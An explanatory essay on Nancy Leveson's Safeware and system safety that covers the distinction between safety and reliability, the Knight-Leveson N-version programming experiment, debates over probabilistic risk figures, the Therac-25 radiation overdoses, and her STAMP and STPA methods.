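# Nancy Leveson's Safeware (1995) and System Safety for Software-Controlled Systems

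## What is Safeware, and why does it treat safety and reliability as different things?

*Safeware: System Safety and Computers* (1995) is a book by Nancy Leveson about how computers contribute to accidents and how engineers can design machines that stay safe when software controls them. Leveson is a computer scientist who worked at the University of Washington when the book came out and later moved to MIT. In the first week of her first faculty job, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned her to ask for help with "software safety" on a torpedo project. She knew nothing about it but agreed to look, as she recalls in the preface to her second book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

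The caller worked in system safety, a profession that identifies hazards early and designs the whole system to eliminate or control them. It grew out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s, and Leveson extended it to software. Until then, the Air Force had blamed most crashes on pilots and corrected designs after each accident, a routine that engineers called "fly-fix-fly". It could not blame pilots for missile accidents. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) reports that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service. In another accident, a missile fell the last five feet and wrecked its silo because the elevator's designers had planned the counterweights for raising a fuelled missile and had forgotten that crews would also need to lower one. Every designer on these projects had been responsible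 for safety, so nobody looked after the places where one designer's work met another's. The Air Force issued its first system safety specification in 1962, and a standard for all military procurement, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969.

The book has four parts. Leveson begins with the nature of risk and the causes of accidents, including human error, then covers the history and principles of system safety, then definitions and models of accidents. The last part takes up most of the book and describes a working safety programme, from management and hazard analysis to interface design and verification. Appendices describe the Therac-25 radiation overdoses and disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl. In *Accidents waiting to happen* (1995), a review for Times Higher Education, the Oxford researcher Jonathan Bowen pointed out that computers had no part in many of these accidents. He expected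 the book to become a classic, but thought it covered industry standards and formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and reason about software, too briefly.

### The vocabulary

A *loss*, or accident, is an unacceptable outcome, such as a passenger's death, wrecked equipment or a failed mission. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as a train's automatic doors being open while it moves. The designer can control the doors but not whether someone is leaning on them. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a loss with its severity.

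*Reliability* is the probability that a component performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. For the door motor, that might be the probability that it opens and closes the doors on command for a year. An *interlock* is a device or check that blocks a dangerous action unless a safe condition holds, such as a switch that cuts power to the door motor until the wheels stop. A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, here "doors open in motion", and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, often with a probability for each.

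### From worn-out parts to flawed requirements

Engineers once had good reason to treat reliability as a measure of safety. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, explains that they could test an electromechanical machine almost exhaustively and remove its design errors before anyone used it. Only random wear remained. If accidents start with a worn part, longer-lasting parts make a machine safer, and its reliability is a fair approximation of its safety.

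None of this carries over to software. Exhaustive testing is infeasible. Leveson writes in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that her group's model of one aircraft collision-avoidance system had about $10^{40}$ states. Programs also don't wear out, so any fault in one is a design fault that was there from the start.

In Leveson's account, the most important faults are in the requirements, which state what the program should do. One F-16's computer raised the landing gear while the aircraft was on the runway, because a test pilot had given the command and nobody had asked for a check for weight on the wheels. The program met its specification but damaged the aircraft. Leveson also describes requirements that omit necessary behaviour, and programs that do more than their requirements specify.

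She says that nearly all software-related accidents have this origin. This is her judgement as an investigator, and she gives no count in the 2017 article. It is also hard to tell a missing requirement from poor programming. An F-18 crashed after a mechanical failure caused data to reach its computer faster than the software could handle, and engineers could disagree about which of the two was to blame. But the distinction between safety and reliability requires only that some accidents happen when every part has met its specification.

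So nobody can judge a program safe by examining the program alone. The Therac-25 reused code from the earlier Therac-20, where the hardware had prevented the same flaws from causing harm.

### The chemical reactor

Leveson's standard example comes from Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who wrote about plant accidents. She tells it in full in the white paper and uses it again in *Engineering a Safer World*. At a batch reactor in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the vessel and of water into a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm.

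One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. Following the rule, it sounded the alarm and held every control at its current setting, which kept the water flow low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the reactor's contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Each component had worked as specified. Leveson calls a loss of this kind a *component interaction accident*. A fault tree that covered only component failures would have missed it, and a more reliable computer would have held the water at the same low rate. Freezing the controls is a sensible rule when the plant is running steadily but a bad one just after the catalyst goes in, and someone has to consider the chemistry and the program together to see that. Once someone has seen the problem, it can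 be fixed easily by opening the water valve before the catalyst valve.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. Railway signals that turn red whenever a circuit breaks may fail every week and delay trains without hurting anyone. Sometimes making a system more reliable can make it less safe. Leveson notes that a stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

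The distinction depends partly on what counts as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that engineers should define failure by a system's effect on its user rather than by departure from a written specification. By that definition the reactor failed, and a reliability figure for the whole plant would have had to include the release. Leveson, by contrast, argues that a plant can produce chemicals on schedule for years while leaking poison. Production is the plant's mission, and not harming the neighbours is a constraint on how it carries out that mission. If engineers write the constraint into the requirements, much of the disagreement is about wording. Even then, studying how often the parts break would not have revealed the flaw in the reactor.

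Several of the software myths that Leveson attacks in *Safeware* confuse safety with reliability. One is that more reliable software makes a system safer, to which the reactor is a counterexample. Another is that reused software is safer because it has worked well for a long time. It built that record in a different machine, and the record may make engineers complacent about the new one. A third is that software is easy to change. Editing the code is easy, but keeping the system safe is hard, and an error introduced by the change can go unnoticed for years.

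### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Engineers traditionally compensate for an unreliable part by installing several. Identical copies of a program don't help, since they all make the same mistake on the same input. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his colleague Liming Chen had therefore proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system acts on the majority's output. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

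Leveson and John Knight of the University of Virginia tested that assumption and published the result in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program to decide from radar points whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

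Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The experiment counted the inputs on which two or more versions failed together. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and failures are independent, the chance that none fails on a given input is $P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i)$, and the chance that exactly one fails is $P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j)$. The chance that two or more fail is therefore $1 - P_0 - P_1$. Using the measured failure rates, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would produce about 127 such inputs in a million. There were 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed.

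The programmers had made mistakes in the same places. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one tested for an angle of zero but forgot the angle of 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately get the same parts wrong.

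This weakened the case for redundancy, but majority voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Given the individual failure rates, the figure would have been about 0.000001 if the versions had failed independently, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overstated the benefit more than thirtyfold. Even perfect independence would not have helped in the chemical reactor case, because every team would have received the same bad rule.

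Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked Knight and Leveson's study for years. They said that it measured casual classroom programming, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said their own experiments had found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates, and that the students had tested their work before the acceptance tests. They argued that UCLA's 64-page specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, which reduces diversity. They also pointed out that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the code but never tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.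 The best reply came from a NASA-led team that included Kelly, which ran 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Joseph also objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when a majority of versions agree on the *same* wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a program that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of reliability, but by Leveson's own argument, whether it is true of safety depends on the setting. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed, which is an excellent use of versions that fail differently. An aircraft in flight may have no comparable safe state to switch to.

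Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for one small problem. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same problem to AI coding agents. Of 69 programs in three languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. These 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent, and many shared one geometrical mistake about the smallest circle enclosing three points. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence for the technique. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the original average. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173.

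### Can software risk have a number?

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates the likelihood of an accident from the probabilities of component failures and other events. Leveson objects that such estimates leave out some causes of accidents. She describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second for use if the first stuck. Analysts had correctly judged that both were unlikely to fail together. But the designers had wired the indicator light to show that power had reached the first valve, not that the valve had moved. The valve stuck but the light came on, so the operator left the second valve shut, and the system exploded. Multiplying small probabilities also assumes that the events are unrelated. At Bhopal, the scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of action at once. This would have been an incredible coincidence if the outages were unrelated,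 but management had let all four systems lapse.

Leveson argues that no one can give a specific software flaw a meaningful probability, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so would know enough to fix it. She also says that for every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, somebody had produced a risk assessment concluding that the accident could not happen. This is strong evidence that organisations misuse risk assessments, but weaker evidence about how accurate the assessments are, because a sample of accidents leaves out the systems for which the assessment was right.

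Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, hold that probability is unavoidable. They agree that a program is deterministic, so an input that makes it fail once will make it fail every time. But nobody knows which inputs will arrive or where the remaining faults are, so failures appear random from the outside. Littlewood and Strigini can estimate how often a program fails without knowing the flaw responsible, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. I think this successfully answers Leveson's argument about specific flaws, because an unknown flaw can still have a measurable effect.

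The same mathematics limits how much reliability testing can demonstrate. If a program fails on a fraction $p$ of demands, the chance that it passes $n$ representative tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 99% confident that $p$ is below one in a thousand, that chance must be at most 0.01, which requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. Showing that $p$ is below one in ten thousand requires about 46,000. The civil aviation standard is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, and by the same reasoning the test would last about 4.6 billion hours, or half a million years. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, for both single programs and multiple versions.

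Faster computers have since made long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the test itself then comes into doubt, including whether its standard of correctness can be trusted. This matters for the reactor, whose program passes every test if the standard is the written specification. Littlewood and Strigini see it as a merit of probabilistic reasoning that it can show how little reason there is for confidence in a system before it enters service.

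Both sides agree that no one can demonstrate the most extreme reliability figures in advance. Leveson has shown that a calculation built from component failures can miss the cause of an accident altogether, and Littlewood and Strigini have shown that modest claims about a program's failure rate can rest on real measurements. They disagree about whether engineers should make decisions without a numerical estimate.

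Leveson's evidence that they can is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, and it certifies boats only on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that rest on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. Forecasts of failure do not qualify. Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. In the following 54 years, Leveson reports, it lost no SUBSAFE-certified boat. (The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had no certificate.)

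The average of one loss every three years makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. Leveson lists twelve losses from 1915 to 1944 and only three from 1945 to 1963, so the rate had already fallen. Even at the later rate, the Navy would have lost eight or nine more boats by 2017, so the improvement is hard to dismiss. It shows that a programme can manage a grave hazard for decades without using probabilities to certify boats.

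SUBSAFE's record does not establish that leaving out the probabilities made the boats safe. The programme also has independent technical authorities, constant audits, strict control of materials and training built around past losses, and one record is not enough to separate their effects. SUBSAFE covers only keeping the hull watertight and recovering from flooding, which depend heavily on welds, pipes and valves. Inspectors can examine those one at a time, but software has no parts that are as easy to inspect.

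The line between verifiable fact and forecast is also less clear than the rule suggests. A log of 4,600 tests without a failure is a verifiable fact, but the inference from it is a forecast. Before the submarine *Thresher* sailed for the last time, a shipyard inspected 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints and found 14% of them substandard. Leveson writes that this sample suggests more than 400 joints in the whole submarine could have been bad. The accident's investigators asked whether anyone had worked out the full extent of the problem, and what could have justified letting the submarine sail without repairs.

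## What went wrong with the Therac-25?

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government company, made it and installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Clark Turner was a lawyer studying for a doctorate under Leveson. Leveson retold the case two years later in *Medical Devices*, the first appendix to *Safeware*.

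### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated a beam of electrons and had two treatment modes. For tumours near the skin, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration and the electrons entered the patient directly. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped flattener that made the field uniform. The flattener blocked so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. If that current reached a patient without the target and flattener in the way, the dose would be enormous.

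A rotating turntable carried the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. It had a third position, called field light, in which a mirror and an ordinary lamp showed the operator where the beam would land. Nobody expected the beam to run in that position, so it had no ion chamber to measure the dose.

AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks. Software both moved the turntable and checked that it had reached the right place. One programmer wrote the code over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and leaving very little documentation.

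### The six overdoses

Leveson and Turner give doses in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, though a small area of the body can tolerate more.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm |
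| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure | Needed surgery and skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

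These figures are rough. When clinics later simulated the faults, the dose varied enormously from one Therac-25 to another because the software started the machines at different pulse rates.

### Tyler, March 1986

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center for his ninth treatment after the removal of a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. The operator left the shielded treatment room and typed in the details, but entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. This was a common slip, since most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries. AECL had added that shortcut after operators complained that typing everything twice took too long. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned on the beam.

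The machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation on the sheet attached to the machine was that this was a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed that 6 units had been delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested. It also showed a "treatment pause", the milder of the machine's two kinds of stop, which she could clear with a single key. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and she had learned in training that it had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the same message reappeared.

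The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key, and he felt a second shock in his arm. She could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He pounded on the door until she opened it. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre wide. The display had read low because the radiation had saturated the ion chambers, which could not measure a dose that high.

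AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator corrected the same slip for another patient, with the same result.

This time the operator remembered exactly what she had typed. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and they found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the prescription had to be edited quickly.

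The program ran several tasks at the same time, and they communicated through shared variables without proper synchronisation. One task could change a variable after another had read it but before the other had acted on it. This kind of fault is called a *race condition*, because the result depends on the order in which the tasks happen to run. In Leveson and Turner's reconstruction, the sequence at Tyler was as follows:

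1. The operator entered "x" and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable and set a flag to record that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine used one byte of that variable to load the beam settings for X-rays. It then started to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over. The routine should have noticed the edit, but because of a coding mistake it looked for edits only while it was setting the first magnet.
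4. A separate task used the other byte to move the turntable, and this task did pick up the change. The turntable went to the electron position.
5. When the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine saw the "complete" flag and moved on. The flag showed only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, and the routine never reread the beam settings.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the program did not check that the two matched. As a stopgap, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to pull the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its hazards.

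### Yakima, January 1987

The second fatal flaw was in a different part of the program. A patient at Yakima was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The beam came on with the mirror still in place. Because there was no ion chamber in that position, the console displayed no dose. The machine paused after five or six seconds, and the operator pressed "P", which gave the patient a second exposure.

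During setup, the program ran a test routine several hundred times while it waited for other tasks to finish. Each pass added one to a counter, and another task checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. According to AECL, the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment. AECL fixed the flaw by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one to it.

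Ordinary testing was unlikely to find either flaw. Ed Miller of the FDA pointed out that both accidents required the operator to act within a very short time, and that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. An AECL manager told the agency that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them nine months after Tyler.

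### The risk figures

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. They counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The tree still contained a box labelled "Computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$, and another for the wrong energy, with a probability of $10^{-11}$. Leveson notes that the analysts justified neither number. At Tyler, the computer applied the beam settings for the wrong mode because of a programming error, the kind of error that the analysis had excluded.

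Testing could not have supported such numbers either. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant hours of use. Even if the software had run that long without a failure, AECL could have concluded with 99% confidence only that it fails less often than about once in 590 hours. Littlewood and Strigini would therefore have had as much reason as Leveson to reject AECL's figures.

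AECL made its most damaging numerical claim after the Hamilton accident. The machine had stopped five times in a row, showing "no dose" each time, and the operator had kept pressing "P". AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch system so that a single faulty switch could no longer make the computer misread the position, and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Yet AECL told the FDA that it could not be sure of the accident's cause. Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from the failure probability of a switch, typically $10^{-5}$. The calculation may have been right about the switches, but it did not cover overdoses with another cause.

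Yakima received its modified machine in September 1985. In December, a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered many explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also asked AECL, which sent two pages of reasons why its machine could not be responsible. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The staff recorded the cause as unknown and continued to use the machine until the overdose of January 1987.

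In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL add a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to stop treatment completely, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing "P". AECL did not install the device at the time and only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. An independent position check would have been directly relevant at Yakima in 1987, but it would probably not have been enough at Tyler, where the turntable was in the correct position for electrons but the beam was wrong.

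### The same flaw in the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same flaw in the Therac-20 his centre used to train students. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger found that certain editing sequences caused it through the same flaw that had led to the Tyler overdoses. New students triggered it because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Nobody was irradiated, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on.

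This is the best evidence in the case for Leveson's view that safety depends on the whole machine. But the protection also hid the flaw. The fuses had been blowing since the Chicago centre acquired its machine, and nobody had traced the problem to the software. An interlock that keeps stopping a machine can give early warning, but only if someone finds out why it is stopping.

### Why "software error" was not enough

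Leveson and Turner accept that software contributed to the accidents but reject "software error" as the cause. If it were the cause, they argue, the only ways to prevent similar accidents would be to write perfect software, which is impossible, or to keep software out of dangerous machines. Both conclusions are too pessimistic, because engineers can design a machine that stays safe when its software fails. The sequence of accidents supports their argument, since correcting the Tyler software flaw would not have fixed the counter flaw at Yakima.

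Leveson blames several failings of management and engineering. AECL, the manufacturer, trusted its software enough to remove hardware interlocks, so a single software error could cause an overdose. Its programming practices were apparently poor, and it relied too heavily on its risk assessments. It also had no effective procedure for following up reports of accidents. Soon after the first overdose, Tim Still, the physicist in Marietta, asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam. Three days later, its engineers told him that it could not. In February 1986, AECL told the hospital in Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had sent an engineer to investigate one at Hamilton the previous summer.

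Regulation also had gaps. To sell the Therac-25 in the United States, AECL only had to show that it was substantially equivalent to a machine already on the market. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not until Congress changed the law in 1990. Leveson and Turner praise the FDA's work after it learned of the Tyler accidents. They give much of the credit for the repairs to the machine's users, who found the problems, formed a group and pressed AECL for changes.

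Their judgement that the user interface is "a side issue" is harder to accept. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of an accident that killed two patients, lists among the causes the poor interface, the obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently once it had detected that something was very wrong. A better interface would not have removed either software flaw, but it could have prevented some of the harm. At Tyler and Yakima, operators gave patients a second exposure because the machine prompted them to continue and displayed a low dose or none.

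In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and the advice stood until August. The fifth and final revision of AECL's plan corrected the known flaws and made more than 20 other software changes. The hardware changes mattered more to Leveson's argument. AECL added a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did, and a device that showed the turntable's position independently of the computer. Other interlocks blocked the beam in the field-light position and required the target and flattener to be in place for X-rays. Any problem with dose measurement now stopped treatment completely, and the operator had to enter everything again.

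Miller wrote afterwards that the FDA could not be certain that AECL had found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose, but was confident that the new protections would prevent a catastrophe. A later safety analysis led to ten more hardware changes. As part of that analysis, an inspector checked the code and found no errors in the routines that spread the beam and selected its energy, but the routines were too complex for him or her to be confident in them. AECL therefore backed up both routines with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The analysis still gave every kind of software fault a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, which Leveson and Turner compare to assigning one rate to every possible failure of a car.

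### How far the evidence goes

No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner had no direct information about AECL's management or quality control, so they inferred most of what they say about either from letters and testimony. Lawyers in one of the lawsuits tried to question the programmer, but the parties settled before they could, and nobody at AECL who testified could describe the programmer's training or experience. The explanation of the Tyler flaw comes from AECL's description to the FDA, which Leveson and Turner say leaves some questions unanswered.

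No one can now identify the flaw responsible for any of the first three accidents, but there are good reasons to suspect the software. Miller thought the Hamilton overdose was probably the same as the one at Yakima in 1987, and the two Yakima patients had similar striped burns.

The case is also less typical than its fame suggests. *Electronic Voting Systems and the Therac-25* describes it as widely studied in computing ethics courses, and Saltzer's MIT teaching notes (1996) use it to introduce students to the risks of computers. But Leveson and Turner call it "fairly unique" because it involved coding errors rather than flawed requirements. A student who knows only the Therac-25 might conclude that careful programming is the main defence, but it would not have prevented the accident at Kletz's chemical reactor.

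It is not always clear whether the Therac-25's software faults were coding errors or missing requirements. The counter that returned to zero was plainly bad code. The lack of any check that the beam matched the turntable looks more like a missing requirement, but AECL had so little documentation that it is hard to tell. The case strongly illustrates what happens when a company removes interlocks, trusts unsupported numbers and dismisses reports of injuries, but it is a weaker example of an accident in which the software meets its specification.

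Leveson returned to the case in 2017 to review its lessons. She found that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software and assuming that reused code was safe. Nearly all the standards for safety-critical software focused on whether a program was implemented correctly, rather than on finding the right safety requirements. Audit trails had become common, but they produced so much data that engineers often noticed a problem only after a serious event. In reviews of newer safety-critical systems, she was surprised to find interfaces that let an operator silence alarms without showing the next operator that the alarms were off. She thought the FDA's follow-through had been weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them.

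Leveson's review is not based on a survey, but radiation overdoses did continue. Saltzer's notes mention 28 patients overdosed in Panama in 2001, five of whom died, and Leveson cites a 2010 series of newspaper reports on further radiation therapy accidents. She concluded, "We aren't learning enough today from the events."

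## What did Leveson propose in place of reliability analysis, and how well does it work?

The programme set out in *Safeware* begins while the project is still a concept, when hazards are easy to remove. Engineers look for hazards and turn each one into requirements. For example, the hazard "doors open while the train is moving" becomes a rule that the door program must ignore an "open" command until the wheels have stopped. The programmers then know what the program must never do as well as what it should do.

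Leveson also ranks the remedies. The best is to eliminate the hazard, for example by replacing a flammable solvent with water. If that is impossible, engineers should make the hazard less likely, for example with an interlock. The third choice is to control a hazard that has already arisen, as a relief valve does when the pressure in a tank climbs. The last is to limit the damage, for example with an evacuation plan.

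This programme depends on finding out how each hazard could arise, and in 1995 engineers mostly did that with older tools such as fault trees. By about 2000 Leveson was discouraged because, as she recalls in the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, engineers were diligently analysing safety with little apparent effect on accidents. She decided that the tools relied on assumptions about accidents that no longer held.

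### From chains of failures to loops of control

Most of the older tools treat an accident as a chain of events, usually failures. Leveson and Stephanopoulos give the example of a tank that ruptures. Moisture corrodes the metal, the metal weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Engineers can look for a remedy at each link, such as keeping moisture out or making the walls thicker.

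That works well for a tank, but less well when one cause weakens many links at once. Leveson argues this in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), using the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an example. Alarms and level sensors were out of order because managers had put off maintenance. The control board gave operators inaccurate information, trailers stood too close to a dangerous unit, and the company's culture discouraged staff from reporting safety problems. Few of these were random equipment failures. An analyst also has to choose where a chain starts, and starting with an operator's mistake makes the operator look like the cause.

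Leveson introduced her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in 2004 and developed it in *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, meaning that a *safety constraint* was not enforced. A safety constraint is a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. The analyst asks what should have enforced the constraint and why it did not. Component failures still matter, but only as one of several ways to lose control.

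The basic unit of STAMP is a feedback loop. A *controller*, which may be a person or a program, sends commands, or *control actions*, to a *controlled process* such as a reactor. Sensors send the controller feedback about the process's state. The controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, its internal representation of that state. In a person this is a mental model, and in a program it may be a few variables. If the model is wrong, a controller can follow its rules perfectly and still cause an accident.

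In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson illustrates this with the accident of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw. As a sensible precaution, its software blocked reverse thrust in the air. But the aircraft skidded on a film of water after touching down, and the feedback to the software indicated that the aircraft was still flying. The pilots knew they had landed and commanded reverse thrust, but the software blocked it, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

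Control loops are also arranged in levels to form a *control structure*, in which commands go down and feedback comes up. Managers control operators through training, procedures and staffing, and learn from the operators' reports. Regulators control the company through rules and inspections. A parallel branch covers development, where designers and their managers can introduce flaws long before operation begins.

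### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this model into a method for finding hazards' causes in advance. Leveson and her MIT colleague John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). It has four steps:

1. The analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the safety constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. They draw the control structure.
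3. They examine each control action and ask when it would lead to a hazard. An *unsafe control action* is a command that is missing, wrongly given, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
4. They write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how the system could fail to carry out a safe one.

A team can start the analysis as soon as it knows roughly who or what will control what. Older methods need a fairly detailed design, and by the time one exists, changes are expensive.

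For the Therac-25's "beam on" command, for example, the loss is a patient's injury or death from radiation or an untreated cancer. The hazard is a dose far above or below the prescription. One safety constraint is that the beam must stay off unless the turntable's position and the beam settings both match the prescribed treatment.

In the control structure, the operator sends the prescription and commands to the computer, which controls the turntable, the magnets and the accelerator. Position switches and ion chambers send feedback to the computer, which displays some of it to the operator. The hospital, AECL and the regulators sit above them. The computer's command to the accelerator could be unsafe in each of the four ways:

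| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The computer does not turn the beam on when the patient is ready and the machine is correctly set |
| Wrongly given | The computer turns the beam on when the turntable is in the field-light position |
| Mistimed | The computer turns the beam on before the turntable and magnets have finished moving |
| Wrong duration | The computer keeps the beam on after delivering the prescribed dose, or stops it too soon |

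One loss scenario for the wrongly given command is based on the second Yakima accident. The turntable is in the field-light position, but the program skips the position check because its counter has just returned to zero. In its process model, the machine is now ready for treatment, so it turns the beam on. This scenario leads to two requirements. The program must read the turntable's position immediately before every "beam on" command, and an interlock outside the computer must block the beam if the position is wrong.

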